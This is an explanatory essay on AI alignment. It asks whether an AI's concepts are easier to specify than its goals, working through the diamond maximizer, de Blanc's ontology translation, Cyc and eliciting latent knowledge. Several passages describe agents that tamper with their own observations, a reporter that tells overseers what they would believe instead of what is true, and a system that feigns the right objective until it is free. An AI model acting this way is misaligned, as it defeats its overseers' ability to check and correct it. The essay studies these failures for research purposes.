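# Whether Specifying an AI's Ontology Is Easier Than Specifying Its Objective

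## What it means to specify an ontology or an objective

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. Much of it concerns systems that plan, which predict the results of each available course of action and take the one whose results score best. A planner needs a model of the world, built from a set of concepts (its ontology), and a standard for scoring results (its objective). Researchers disagree about which is easier to specify. Some think the ontology is easier, and that once people have written down, found or constrained the AI's concepts, most of the problem of giving it the right goal becomes tractable. Others expect this approach to fail because hand-written concepts break, because the concepts a machine learns may not translate into human ones, or because nobody can choose the concepts without first consulting human values.

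A *world model* is the part of an AI that represents how things are and predicts what will happen. Its *ontology* is the set of concepts, or variables, it uses to do this. A forecasting program that stores pressure, temperature and humidity for each cell of a grid has those quantities as its ontology. Storms are not part of that ontology, though a meteorologist may see one in the program's output. Most variables in a rich world model are *latent variables*, unobserved quantities that the system infers to explain what it observes. For example, a system may infer from a camera's pixel values that a tree is in front of the camera. More footage does not always determine the values of latent variables. As John Wentworth notes in *The Pointers Problem*, an online essay on how human values refer to the world, even a perfect reasoner could not work out from a video of a tree where each of its atoms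 is.

The word *objective* can refer to what the designers intend a system to bring about or to what the system actually steers towards, and the two can differ. Specifying an objective concerns the intended one. Whether a trained system then pursues it is a separate problem.

### Why an objective needs an ontology

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, gives the basic arrangement in mathematical form. At each time step an agent sends an action to its environment and receives an observation. Call the whole record so far h. The agent first infers a model. Among the programs q that could have produced the record, it picks the one that maximises P(h | q) · ρ(q), where P(h | q) is the probability that q gives to the record and ρ(q) is a prior that favours short programs. The winning program has internal states of its own, and these are the latent variables, Z. The agent then computes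 utility from those states:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) · U(h, z), summed over all the values z that Z could take.

Suppose Z holds a single yes-or-no variable, whether a patient is in pain, and U is 1 if the patient is not in pain and 0 otherwise. If the model assigns "no pain" a probability of 0.9, the utility is 0.9. Hibbard gives the example of his dogs. He cannot see them, but he is content because he believes they are resting in the kitchen, which he infers from not hearing them.

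An objective can be written as a function U(Z), which assigns numbers to the things in its domain. For an objective about the outside world, the ontology supplies that domain. *Maximise the number of paperclips* has no meaning for a system whose world model contains no paperclips, a point made in *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, an essay on machine representations. De Blanc (2011) adds in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* that a programmer who assigns utilities to states by hand must understand what the states are. Programmers normally understand the states in an ontology they designed, but it is doubtful that they understand those in one the agent learned from experience.

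A full, direct specification of an objective therefore includes an ontology, or at least the part the objective refers to. On one reading, this makes the claim that ontologies are easier to specify trivially true, because part of a task can't be harder than the whole. The more useful comparison is between how hard it is to specify Z and how hard it is to specify U once Z is given.

How much work goes into specifying the ontology and how much into the objective depends on the task. Hibbard distinguishes environments that designers know completely, in part, or not at all. Chess is known completely, so the rules supply the board and pieces, and the objective then takes one line. If designers know nothing about an environment, they cannot define an objective over the model. The physical world is known in part, and both the ontology and the objective take work to specify. For example, an objective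 that mentions health, wealth and happiness needs variables that pick out people and their happiness (Z) and a rule for how much of one person's wealth may be used to buy another person's health (U).

Wentworth argues that the conceptual difficulty lies in specifying the ontology. People care about how things really are, not about their own estimates, but the things they care about are high-level objects in their own world models, such as other people, trees and cars. Some of these objects may not exist. Someone can sincerely want ghosts to be happy, and making an AI's model more accurate will not reveal a variable that corresponds to ghosts. If Wentworth is right, the hard part of specifying values is saying what their inputs refer to, and the ontology is harder to specify than the objective.

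### Objectives that avoid naming the concepts

Designers can try to avoid Z altogether by having the agent maximise a reward signal that arrives among its observations, or do whatever an overseer would approve of. De Blanc grants that this is attractive because the set of possible inputs stays the same however much the agent revises its picture of the world. But he finds it unsatisfactory because designers want changes in the world, and a reward is only a proxy that the agent may learn to manipulate.

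Hibbard recounts a thought experiment by Ring and Orseau that makes the worry precise. An agent has access to a "delusion box", a device that lets it rewrite its own observations. Let P be the agent's estimate of the probability that the box exists, and let r, which is less than 1, be the average reward it can earn without the box. The agent can expect a reward of at least P if it uses the box and at most rP + (1 − P) if it doesn't. As the agent explores and P approaches 1, the first bound approaches 1 and the second falls to r, so a reward maximiser uses the box. Hibbard notes that this argument is not a complete proof. His remedy is the U(Z) arrangement, since an agent that scores inferred states of the world gains nothing by falsifying its observations of them. He shows this with two worked examples rather than a general theorem.

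Approval has a similar problem. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows people pictures from possible worlds and asks them for a ranking. If one world contains a mass killing in a little-reported country, most of its pictures do not show the killing, so people rank that world as high as the others. The graves appear mostly in news footage, so the AI concludes that people want killings kept out of the news. Asking people to rank the AI's actions instead helps only if they can foresee the effects, have an accurate model of the world, and understand the concepts involved. A premodern thinker could not have ranked proposals for genetic engineering. In a follow-up essay, *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, Abram Demski notes that even a perfect model of human judgement would select for options that look good to people, whether or not they are good.

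Designers also have to define "approve." If it means that a person presses a button, the objective is about the agent's inputs, and the delusion box problem returns. If it means what the overseer would say with full knowledge of the consequences, approval is itself a latent variable, and it is hard to specify because it concerns a person in a situation that never occurs. An indirect objective of this kind leaves designers fewer concepts to define, but those few are hard to check. Wentworth exempts only systems that purely imitate people, which he thinks have different problems, mostly inherited from the people they imitate.

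### Writing, finding and forcing

People use the phrase "specifying an ontology" for three different jobs.

People can write an ontology by hand as a list of kinds, properties and relations, and this is still normal practice in software. *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system, LAMP, in which a planning agent, a building agent and a verifying agent all consult one explicit ontology of their domain, so they do not have to rely only on what a language model learned in training. According to the paper, an ontology can make goals and constraints explicit and checkable, but it cannot determine which values a system should adopt. In the notation above, specifying Z therefore does not specify U.

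Alternatively, the AI learns its world model from data, and people then look inside the model for the counterpart of a given human concept, which is called *ontology identification*. In an early version, Hibbard's proposal for the physical world, the designer supplies specifications such as texts, images, recordings or tables of numbers, and the agent matches them to structures in its learned model. For example, a name, an address and some photographs could together specify a particular person.

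The remaining task is to make a learned model use concepts that people chose beforehand. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* discusses loading an ontology into an AI and "locking" it, so that later learning cannot replace it. For instance, one might restrict a system to the concepts of fundamental physics so that it has more difficulty modeling human psychology and manipulating people. The essay suggests that a locked system may be unable to absorb new evidence reliably, because it cannot form new concepts.

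A claim that ontologies are easy to specify may hold for some of these jobs but not others. Writing a list of concepts takes little work, but the list may fit the world badly. A learned model fits its data well, but finding a particular concept in it takes work.

### What "easier" could mean

An ontology is easier to specify than an objective in the sense that people have to supply less information. The term P(h | q) in Hibbard's set-up scores a world model against raw experience, so the environment supplies most of the information about Z without human labelling. Nothing in the environment scores U in this way, so information about U has to come from people, directly or through their behaviour. De Font-Reaulx, in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, points out that humans care about far more than their actions can show, so an AI has to predict most of their values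 from a small sample.

Errors in a world model are easier to detect than errors in an objective. A model that is wrong about the weather makes bad forecasts, which people can check against what happens, whereas a wrong objective makes no forecasts to check. This advantage is limited, because prediction tests a model only on what the system observes. Wentworth objects that accuracy usually means accuracy about sense data, whereas the inputs to human values are latent. Two models can predict every observation equally well and still divide up the unobserved part of the world differently. There are theorems about this ambiguity.

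I see no general difference between Z and U in how much harm an error does. Some errors in Z are harmless. If a specification matches nothing in the learned model, Hibbard's agent either fails or keeps searching, and its designers can notice. A specification that matches the wrong structure is worse because the objective is U(Z), so even a well-chosen U is applied to the wrong thing. For example, if the variable meant to represent living people also counts convincing recordings of them, choosing the weights carefully will not protect anyone.

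### Why objectives look hard

The traditional argument that objectives are the hard part is that human values have many components, and leaving out even one may ruin the result. In *In Praise of Boredom*, Eliezer Yudkowsky lists sympathy, boredom and consciousness as three qualities and argues that losing any one of them would destroy most of the expected value of the future. A future shaped by a mind without boredom, for example, might repeat one excellent experience forever. This view is still standard. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) lists the fragility of value first among its core problems and counts 24 research agendas that address it, compared with 6 for keeping AI systems open to correction. A more recent overview by a single author, *the open problems of the ai alignment field and their cruxes*, describes unsolved problems with both objectives and ontologies: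 evidence may fail to single out the intended values, and concepts that people have audited may drift without anyone noticing.

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, doubts that small errors are so deadly. She argues that d, the distance between the values an AI learns and the values people hold, need not be zero. Human values already cover a region, because people differ from each other and even one person might arrive at different values after different courses of reflection. Training on more data should also shrink d. She observes that the usual examples of fragility set a whole component of value to zero, which is the sort of mistake people make when writing from memory. A child drawing a face may forget the nose, but image generators that learned from photographs almost never did. She concedes that d could be very large if training produced a system that pretended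 to have the right objective until it was free to act on another.

But an image generator produces typical faces, while a planner looks for whatever scores highest, and a hard enough search will find the places where a learned score and the true one disagree. This is why Demski thinks an approximate value function is almost never good enough. Grace partly answers this elsewhere in her essay, where she doubts that commercial pressure will favour systems that maximise anything so relentlessly. I think her reply answers the missing-nose example but doesn't settle what strong optimisation would do. Her evidence also bears on a different part of the problem from the one she applies it to. A network that has learned what faces look like has learned a concept, which is progress on Z, but it hasn't learned how much faces matter.

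### Whether neural networks have ontologies

Specifying an AI's ontology assumes that it has one, and some researchers doubt that neural networks do. Crediting a network F with an ontology in the required sense means splitting its computation as F(x) = R(O(x)), where O turns the input x into latent variables and R reasons over them in a way that corresponds to some symbolic procedure, such as inference in a Bayesian network (a graph of variables linked by probabilities). A strict version of the claim says that O ends and R begins at a definite point inside the network. There may be no such point, since networks could filter and recombine information from the first layer to the last, with abstractions scattered along the way. A looser version requires only that some pair O and R reproduce what the network does. That may be too easy to satisfy, because if several pairs with different latent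 variables all do so, nothing makes one of them *the* ontology.

Good performance does not settle the question. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that exams written for people are valid tests of a language model only if the model misunderstands concepts in the ways that people do. Otherwise a high score may show only the illusion of understanding. *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* takes a more direct route and checks several architectures, on a simple visual task, against criteria from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, for whom concepts are symbols that combine into larger structures. It treats the question of whether networks fit Fodor's theory as open. So does the title of a preprint from January 2026, *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?*

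The doubt applies to some versions of the claim more than others. In some AI systems, developers train a world model separately and then train an agent to act on its output, so O and R are separate by design. Similarly, whoever writes an ontology by hand knows which variables it contains. The doubt applies more to ontology identification, though this doesn't require dividing the whole network into O and R. To use the patient's pain in an objective, people need to find one quantity inside the network that tracks pain reliably, including in situations unlike those in training. They can look for it without first deciding where perception stops and reasoning starts.

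## Writing the ontology by hand

With a hand-written ontology, designers can define an objective without searching inside a network. *Diamond maximizer* (Yudkowsky, 2015) poses a problem that shows how much this helps. The task is to describe a program that would turn as much of the universe into diamond as physics allows, given a computer of practically unlimited size. Yudkowsky chose diamond because its definition seems precise. The usual explanation of why objectives are hard to specify is that goals such as human happiness involve all the complexity of human values. If the diamond problem is still hard, that explanation is incomplete.

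### The diamond maximizer

The objective counts carbon atoms that share covalent bonds with exactly four other carbon atoms. A carbon atom is any nucleus with six protons and any number of neutrons. The utility of a whole history of the universe is the total time that carbon atoms spend bonded in this way, with time measured as relativity requires. Yudkowsky leaves the exact meaning of "bonded" to the reader, provided the definition has no unexpected maximum at something that people would not call diamond. A reader's comment quotes an earlier wording that mistakenly asked for three carbon neighbours instead of four. Carbon atoms in graphite have three carbon neighbours, so an agent built to that wording would have filled the universe with graphite instead of diamond.

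A simplified version of the problem assumes that the agent runs on a computer separate from the world it models, so it doesn't have to reason about itself, and that it meets no other agents like it. In Yudkowsky's view, the remaining problem is mainly the ontology.

*Ontology identification problem*, an article on Arbital, the online alignment reference work that Yudkowsky started, divides the remaining difficulty into two problems. The first, the unknown substrate, is that designers may not know what the universe is ultimately made of. They can define carbon by its protons and protons by their quarks, but quarks may consist of something nobody has discovered. The second, the unknown representation, is that designers may know exactly what diamonds are and still be unable to find them in the agent's world model.

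The clearest example of an unknown representation is in AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every computer program that could turn its actions into its observations and rewards, gives more weight to programs that are short and predict well, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Designers know what each program's output means, because it has to match the data from, say, a webcam, but they know nothing about how the program works inside. One successful program might contain an atom-by-atom model of the room in an unknown format. Another, in Arbital's most extreme example, might simulate a universe in which an advanced civilisation evolves and has some incentive to predict the webcam's next bit. A rule for counting diamonds would have to work on both programs.

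### An agent that knows only atoms

Writing the ontology by hand is meant to prevent this. Arbital describes hypothetical designers who know about atoms but not what is inside them, as if they were working in 1900. They build AIXI-atomic, a version of AIXI that considers only universes made of classical atoms. Every hypothesis represents each atom as an object with a type number, which is 6 for carbon, and a list of the atoms bonded to it. A diamond counter is then easy to write, since it only has to count the type-6 objects whose lists contain exactly four other type-6 objects.

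Let H be the set of classical atomic universes, e the evidence so far, and D(h, a) the amount of diamond that universe h will contain if the agent takes action a. The agent takes the action that maximises

E(a) = Σ P(h | e) · D(h, a), summed over all h in H.

The thought experiment assumes favorable conditions for the designers. They can adjust their classical physics until it fits everything they have observed, and the agent has a correct rule for converting simulated light into webcam data. The designers have fully specified both the ontology and the objective, and they understand every term.

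Then the agent sees the results of quantum experiments. The true explanation is that atoms have parts that obey quantum mechanics, but H contains no universe of that kind. That explanation started with probability zero, and it stays at zero because Bayesian updating multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability by how well the hypothesis fits the evidence. The agent has to explain the results with classical atoms. A plain atomic universe fits them very badly, but the agent can explain them well with a universe in which classical atoms form an enormous computer that simulates quantum physics and sends the results to the webcam.

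The computer hypothesis is more complicated, but enough evidence outweighs that. Suppose the plain universe takes 1,000 bits to describe and the computer universe takes 5,000. A prior that halves with each extra bit favours the plain universe by a factor of 2^4,000. If the plain universe gives the experimental results a probability of 2^−10,000 and the computer universe gives them 2^−100, the evidence favours the computer universe by 2^9,900. The agent ends up preferring it by 2^5,900. (The numbers are invented, but any agent restricted to H would move in this direction as quantum evidence accumulated.)

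This leaves the agent with no reason to make diamonds in our world. Under the hypothesis it now favours, our diamonds are patterns in the memory of a simulator. The counter counts only type-6 objects, and the only ones it finds are in the outer universe that contains the simulator, so the agent picks whatever action it expects to increase the amount of diamond there. Arbital does not try to predict what the agent would do, and it is hard to see how anyone could.

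Adding quantum universes to H does not help if the counter stays the same. The counter would find no fundamental carbon atoms in those universes and would return the same score, say 0, whatever the agent did. A hypothesis under which every action scores the same does not affect which action the agent chooses. The agent would therefore act as if quantum universes were impossible and choose based on the few remaining hypotheses with fundamental carbon. As Arbital puts it, AIXI-atomic cares only about diamonds made of fundamental carbon.

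Today's designers would use quantum fields instead of classical atoms, and their agent might avoid this failure. But physicists have known about quantum fields for less than a century, and a design that is safe only if current physics is final rests on a large assumption.

A change in how the agent represents the world is probably a more pressing danger than new physics. A realistic agent could not model the world atom by atom. It would think about wings when designing an aeroplane and about atoms when doing chemistry, and connect them through a map with several levels. It could find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovered anything new about what they are made of. Its designers would then again face a representation they did not know, even if their physics was right.

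### Carrying an objective into a new ontology

A sensible diamond maker that learned about nuclei would conclude that "carbon atom" had always meant "nucleus with six protons" and keep making diamonds. Arbital calls the problem of producing this behaviour *utility rebinding*, or redefining an objective in a new ontology after the old one has been replaced. The article goes too far in saying that no candidate formula for it exists, because de Blanc had already published one in 2011. His formula covers only a narrow class of models, and he calls it ad hoc.

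De Blanc's models have a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent takes an action x, the world moves to a new state with probabilities given by a matrix Tˣ, and the agent receives a sensor reading with probabilities given by a matrix A. The old ontology has matrices T₀ˣ and A₀, and the new one has T₁ˣ and A₁. Both ontologies have the same possible actions and sensor readings.

The objective U₀ assigns a number to each old state. To extend it, de Blanc looks for a translation φ that turns each new state into a probability distribution over old states. The new utility of a state s is then the average

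U₁(s) = Σ φ(t | s) · U₀(t), summed over all old states t.

The approach depends on how the agent finds φ. De Blanc wants φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names given to their states. If the models have identical structure, φ should match their states one to one, and if they are nearly identical, the match should be nearly one to one. He expects a good match because both models describe the same reality and so should resemble each other.

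He therefore also looks for a translation in the opposite direction, ψ, and asks that each model be able to stand in for the other. Starting from a new state, the agent should be able to translate it into the old ontology, predict the effect of an action there, translate the result back, and get roughly what the new model predicts directly. Translated states should also produce the right sensor readings. The agent chooses φ and ψ to minimise

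Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ).

Here D(P ‖ Q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly the probabilities Q approximate the probabilities P. For each column of the matrices it adds up P · log(P/Q), and it is zero only when the two agree. (De Blanc writes φ⁻¹ for ψ, though it need not be a true inverse. The sensor terms above follow his description in words, because the matrix sizes in his printed formula do not match.)

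De Blanc's test case is a corridor. The agent at first believes the corridor has four locations, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Then it learns that the corridor has five locations. De Blanc ran a simple search from ten random starting points, found several local solutions, and kept the best. The middle columns of the table give his result, and the last column applies the same translation to another goal, standing at old location 3.

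| New location | Translation into old locations | Utility if the goal is the right end | Utility if the goal is old location 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 (0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

For the original goal, the method gives the intuitive answer, which is to stand at the right-hand end. This goal is easy, though, because the agent has a sensor reading for exactly the state it is supposed to reach. With the other goal, the middle location gets a utility of about a half because the old ontology had no middle location and the method splits the new one evenly between its neighbours, not because the agent is unsure where it is. De Blanc also reports that translating a state into the other ontology and back nearly recovers it, but this overstates the result for the five-location model, where the middle location comes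 back as itself with a weight of only 0.276.

De Blanc suggests that designers could specify a family of possible ontologies and translate the objective into all of them before switching the agent on. He concedes that the computation is not feasible for large ontologies. He also leaves open what to do if the agent gets new sensors or its new model divides time differently.

### Who chose the 0.7?

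Suppose an old ontology has two states, "diamond" with utility 1 and "no diamond" with utility 0. The agent then discovers neutrons, and its new ontology includes a state called "carbon-14 lattice". Carbon-14 has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon. It is heavier, and it is radioactive, but it forms the same chemical bonds. Suppose the translation φ sends the new state to "diamond" with weight 0.7 and to "no diamond" with weight 0.3. Its utility is

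0.7 · 1 + 0.3 · 0 = 0.7.

In de Blanc's method, a carbon-14 diamond's value of 70 percent of an ordinary one comes from comparing predictions, not from anyone's judgment. It therefore depends on what the agent can sense. Considering only the term D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ), suppose the agent has a detector that, according to the old model, reads positive 90 percent of the time for diamond and 10 percent of the time for anything else. If the new model predicts a positive reading 66 percent of the time for a carbon-14 lattice, the best weight w satisfies 0.9w + 0.1(1 − w) = 0.66, which gives w = 0.7. If the detector instead responds only to hardness and reads positive 90 percent of the time for both kinds of diamond, the weight and the utility both rise to 1, even though only the detector has changed.

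A small difference in the weight can completely change what the agent makes. Suppose the agent could make carbon-14 lattice with 60 percent of the effort that ordinary diamond takes. At a weight of 0.7, carbon-14 would yield more utility per unit of effort (0.7/0.6, or about 1.17, against 1), so the agent would make nothing else. At a weight of 0.5, it would make only ordinary diamond. An optimiser gains by finding borderline cases that take less effort, so designers cannot assume that such cases will stay rare.

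The designers could set the weight themselves, but they would then be specifying part of the objective. Yudkowsky's definition does this by allowing any number of neutrons, so it counts carbon-14 in full. Designers in 1900, before neutrons were discovered, would not have known that they needed to decide how to count carbon-14.

People don't much care how the carbon-14 question is answered. Arbital contrasts it with whether a chimpanzee is a person, where the answer matters a great deal. Someone who has met only adult humans and rocks can use "person" as an all-or-nothing category. Once they learn that minds depend on brains, and that brains have parts, they can describe a chimpanzee as having some of a person's parts and abilities, such as a smaller frontal cortex, planning and empathy, but not recursive language. Even if all the facts about its brain were settled, people could still disagree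 about how much its welfare matters. Anyone who redefines "person" in terms of brain regions and abilities is deciding that question, even if they think of the new definition as a technical update.

This weakens the claim that people can specify the ontology first and leave their values for later, by an amount that depends on how many concepts have disputed boundaries. Arbital suggests separating the formal part of the problem from the value-laden part. If carbon had only one isotope, rebinding it to "nucleus with six protons" would require no judgement about values. A good formula might handle all such cases and flag the rest for people to decide. But the flagging has to be reliable, and de Blanc's method doesn't flag anything. It returns 0.496 for the middle of a corridor and would return 0.7 for carbon-14 in the same way, without indicating that one of them might need a human decision.

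*implications of automated ontology identification*, an online discussion of whether a machine could learn human concepts from examples, raises a related puzzle. Suppose a system learns a concept's boundary from a limited set of factual questions and answers. If extending the concept correctly to new cases requires an understanding of human values, it is unclear how the system got that understanding from purely factual data. A participant replies that people learn each other's concepts from very few examples and can tell when someone has understood. This is true of people, but they already share most of their values and much of their upbringing.

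Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, argues that rebinding is several problems of differing difficulty. Changes that only add detail to a model can be easy to handle, as when physicists replaced atomic theory with subatomic theory. In other cases the level of detail stays the same but the context changes. For example, pointing a finger is neutral in one culture and an insult in another. Sometimes the goal refers to nothing, as when someone asks a system to find a sister who does not exist. Pärnpuu's division suggests that success with a corridor, where the new model only adds a location, is weak evidence of success with the other kinds of change.

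### Cyc

The diamond maximizer needs only one concept, but an objective that mentioned people, promises, injuries and property would need thousands, each with its own relations to the others. The largest attempt to write common-sense concepts by hand is Cyc, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began in 1984. His team used a formal logic to write down things that people rarely bother to say, for example that nobody can be in two places at once. They hoped the system would eventually know enough to learn most of the rest by reading. Over about four decades, and with more than a thousand person-years of work, the project accumulated more than a million concepts and roughly 25 million statements about them.

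Cyc found paying users in business and government, and people can inspect its reasoning step by step. But it did not reach the point where it could learn most of its knowledge by reading instead of having people write it by hand. Language models trained on ordinary text acquired much broader common-sense ability without anyone writing the concepts down. Lenat's team also gave up on making the whole collection consistent. They divided it into thousands of contexts called microtheories, each of which is supposed to be internally consistent but may contradict the others. For example, statements about vampires can be true in a context about fiction and false in one about biology.

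Cyc's history shows how much work it takes to write an ontology by hand, and it is strong evidence against the idea that a general ontology is the easy part. It doesn't show whether the result would be safe, because Cyc had no objective like maximising diamond and did not try to control a powerful planner. Cyc's microtheories also show that a large hand-written ontology needs rules about which concepts apply where, so a team defining an objective over it would have to decide which context the objective belonged to.

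People who write ontologies for narrower purposes have an easier job. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ontology and Information Systems* describes the field as an attempt to give machines shared meanings for symbols, stated in mathematics because machines can't rely on human experience and intuition. Practitioners may choose different symbols and define them differently. This causes little trouble in a database of invoices, because the people who run the business decide what counts as an invoice, but nobody can decide what the physical world is made of.

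### Christiano's objection

In the comments on Arbital's article, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano raised the main objection to this line of argument. He thought the difficulty came from the example, because diamond is so easy to define that people are tempted to write down a model of the world and point to the diamonds in it. He wrote that this approach is an obvious dead end for real human values, and he believed everyone agreed. He thought it was almost as obviously a dead end for diamonds. In a separate comment on Yudkowsky's page, he doubted that the diamond problem was much easier than the problem people actually care about.

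Christiano's alternative is indirect specification, in which the designers tell the agent how to learn what people want from what it perceives. The article had described a risk that an agent told to consult its programmers might lose track of them. If it defines a programmer in terms of carbon atoms and then discovers that the universe consists of quantum fields, it may find no programmers anywhere. Christiano replied that a learning agent would not have such a definition. It would learn what "programmer" refers to from experience, as it learned the rest of language, and the same process would work under the new physics. More likely, its beliefs about programmers would adjust along with its beliefs about physics, and would even help to shape them. In the same way, a child can learn that her mother consists of atoms without losing track of her.

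Six months later Christiano still held this view, and he reported that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had independently reached much the same objection. He said that when he pressed researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, they fell back on a subtler justification, and that he knew of no public account of it. He granted that getting an agent to care about things in the world at all is a real problem, but he found the diamond maximizer a strange way to describe it.

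Christiano is right about AIXI-atomic. The agent fails because its designers restricted it to a false physics, and no one proposes to build a powerful system that way. His reply is less convincing about the objective. Learning from perceptions gives an agent accurate beliefs about what people mean by "diamond", but the agent also has to act on that concept rather than on something that merely predicts when people will say the word. If its behaviour is ultimately defined by its inputs, the problem with rewards and approval applies here too. Learning also doesn't remove the borderline cases, because an agent that discovers carbon-14 before anyone else has no human usage to learn from.

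### Readable hypotheses, descriptions and questions

Arbital's proposals don't involve fixing the whole ontology, so part of the objection doesn't apply to them. One, which the article calls a *transparent prior*, is to restrict the agent to a language that people can read, without limiting what it can express. Nobody knows where to look in an arbitrary program for the cause of a picture, but a model built from causes and effects has a definite place for it. The hope is that the simplest good explanation of the world in such a language would already include diamond in a long list of categories, and that designers would know how to find the list.

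The article's example is a dynamic Bayesian network, which represents how a set of variables influence one another over time. According to the article, this approach might fail if the language has no natural way to describe the real world. The best model may then be a network that simulates some other program, which in turn simulates the world, as with the giant atomic computer. A transparent prior therefore needs a language in which the true explanation is short, and the article does not say how designers could check this in advance. Several current research programmes try to build readable world models like this.

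Another proposal is to describe the concept by its structure and search for anything that fits. To find carbon, Arbital suggests looking for things made of six smaller things of one kind, six of another and six of a third, with each larger thing joined to four others like it in a tetrahedron. Designers could repeat the search whenever the agent revised its model, so they wouldn't need to know in advance which category was diamond. But if the smaller things are electrons, protons and neutrons, the description fits carbon-12 and excludes carbon-14, which has eight neutrons. Yudkowsky's definition, on a closely related page, includes both, and neither page draws attention to the difference.

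Designers could also point to a concept through examples, by defining diamonds as the causes of a set of pictures labelled "diamond", which is closer to what Christiano has in mind. But a picture has many causes, including the light that reached the camera, the stone that reflected the light and the geological pressure that formed the stone, so the examples have to rule out the unwanted ones. The article also credits Christiano with a more exotic worry, that an agent able to reason about distant superintelligences might conclude that one of them is simulating agents exactly like it. The most probable cause of its pictures would then be whatever that superintelligence had chosen.

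When several candidates fit, Arbital recommends asking the programmers instead of averaging over the possibilities. This improves on de Blanc's method, where averaging produced the utility of 0.7. Christiano's reply also removes much of the worry about finding the programmers, provided the agent has learned who they are from experience. The Arbital article acknowledges that the problem may be avoidable in practice for systems that don't rewrite themselves, if their representations change slowly enough for people to read the updates. Pärnpuu similarly observed in 2016 that rebinding had not yet become a practical problem because programmers found it easier to step in by hand.

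The programmers can step in effectively as long as they understand the new ontology at least as well as the agent does. Someone in 1900 asked whether a nucleus with eight neutrons counts as carbon would first have to learn from the agent what a neutron is.

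## Finding human concepts inside a learned world model

When designers let an AI learn its ontology from data, they no longer have to guess what the universe is made of, but they have to find their own concepts in what it has learned. Wentworth calls this the *pointers problem*, because a person's latent variables feel to that person like pointers to real things. Let y stand for the latent variables in a person's world model and z for those in the AI's. The person's objective is a function U(y), but the AI works with z, so it can pursue that objective only through a translation f, by maximising U(f(z)). In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth asks when a correct f exists, how to find it, and what "correct" means.

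An AI that simply adopted the person's world model would inherit its mistakes and might predict badly. If it kept its own model, it might have nothing for U to apply to. Wentworth still expects translations to exist for many ordinary concepts. Trees form a pattern that recurs across the Earth, and examining one tree tells an observer something about others, so even a learner with a very different world model would gain by noticing the pattern. (The theory of natural latents develops this expectation.)

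### Concepts that refer to nothing

Ghosts are an easy case, since most people who stopped believing in them would not have to change much else. Demski describes a harder case in an online exchange. Suppose a person justifies almost everything by whether it makes their ancestors happy, then learns that their ancestors are no longer around to be happy or sad. The person might drop every value that rested on ancestor worship, keep the same values without that justification, or keep them under a more abstract idea of what it means to make ancestors happy. They might also keep most of their values and revise the ones that ancestor worship had distorted.

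These responses lead to different behaviour. Someone who looks after a cousin to please their dead grandparents would stop if they dropped that value and carry on if they kept it. An AI with perfect knowledge of the world would still have to choose between the responses, because no fact about the grandparents determines which is right. The translation f therefore depends partly on what the person would want done with a broken concept.

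Demski concludes that an AI should start from human concepts and improve them in ways people would endorse, rather than rely on a translation that designers impose from outside. He reports that many readers objected to an earlier version of this idea because they thought the AI should use its own, better concepts. He applies the same reasoning to beliefs. If an AI believes the moon is made of blue cheese and its user does not trust that belief, the AI can make plans the user would reject even though it has the user's objective exactly right.

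Wentworth agrees that broken concepts need this kind of treatment, but he thinks a general method for matching world models probably exists. When a concept has no counterpart, as with ghosts, the method would have to report an error instead of returning a wrong match. His disagreement with Demski affects how much of the ontology people can specify before they consult their values. Wentworth's view implies that they can specify nearly everything except the concepts that produce errors, while Demski thinks even a successful match needs people's endorsement.

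Another participant in the discussion doubted that there was much of a problem, since an advanced AI will understand English and people could then point to a concept by describing it. Someone replied that "understand" could mean two things. The AI's world model might contain a variable that refers to the same things as the person's word, or the AI might be very good at predicting what people do and say when they use the word. It is unclear whether better prediction eventually produces a variable with the right reference, and even if it does, people still have to identify it.

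### Eliciting latent knowledge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the gap between knowing a fact and predicting what people will say about it. Its example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. A *predictor* takes the camera's view so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs the video that the camera would record. A second model learns to imitate people's judgements of such videos, and the system searches for actions that lead to a video people would like.

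Some of those actions replace the diamond with a fake or put a picture in front of the camera, so the video looks fine. The predictor still predicts this video correctly, so its internal computation must somehow reflect the tampering. The designers therefore add a *reporter*, a part of the network that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" They train it on situations simple enough for people to be sure of the answer and hope that its answers remain true in other situations.

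To analyse this, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the people each reason with a Bayesian network, and that the two networks contain different variables. The training could then produce either of two reporters:

- The *direct translator* computes the human variables from the predictor's. If the predictor has a variable for every point in space that records what is there, the reporter looks for the diamond among those points and checks whether its position is inside the room.
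- The *human simulator* takes the predicted video and the actions, works out what a person who saw them would conclude, and gives that as its answer.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator | Can people label it reliably? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | A diamond | "Yes" | "Yes" | Yes |
| A robber takes it in plain view | An empty pedestal | "No" | "No" | Yes |
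| A robber takes it and clumsily covers the lens with a photograph | The photograph's edges | "No" | "No" | Yes |
| A robber swaps it for a perfect fake | A diamond | "No" | "Yes" | No |

The designers need the reporter for the last row, which is missing from the training data. On the other three rows, the reporters give identical answers, so their loss is identical however many examples the designers collect. If the designers did include the perfect fake, people would label it "yes" and training would favour the human simulator.

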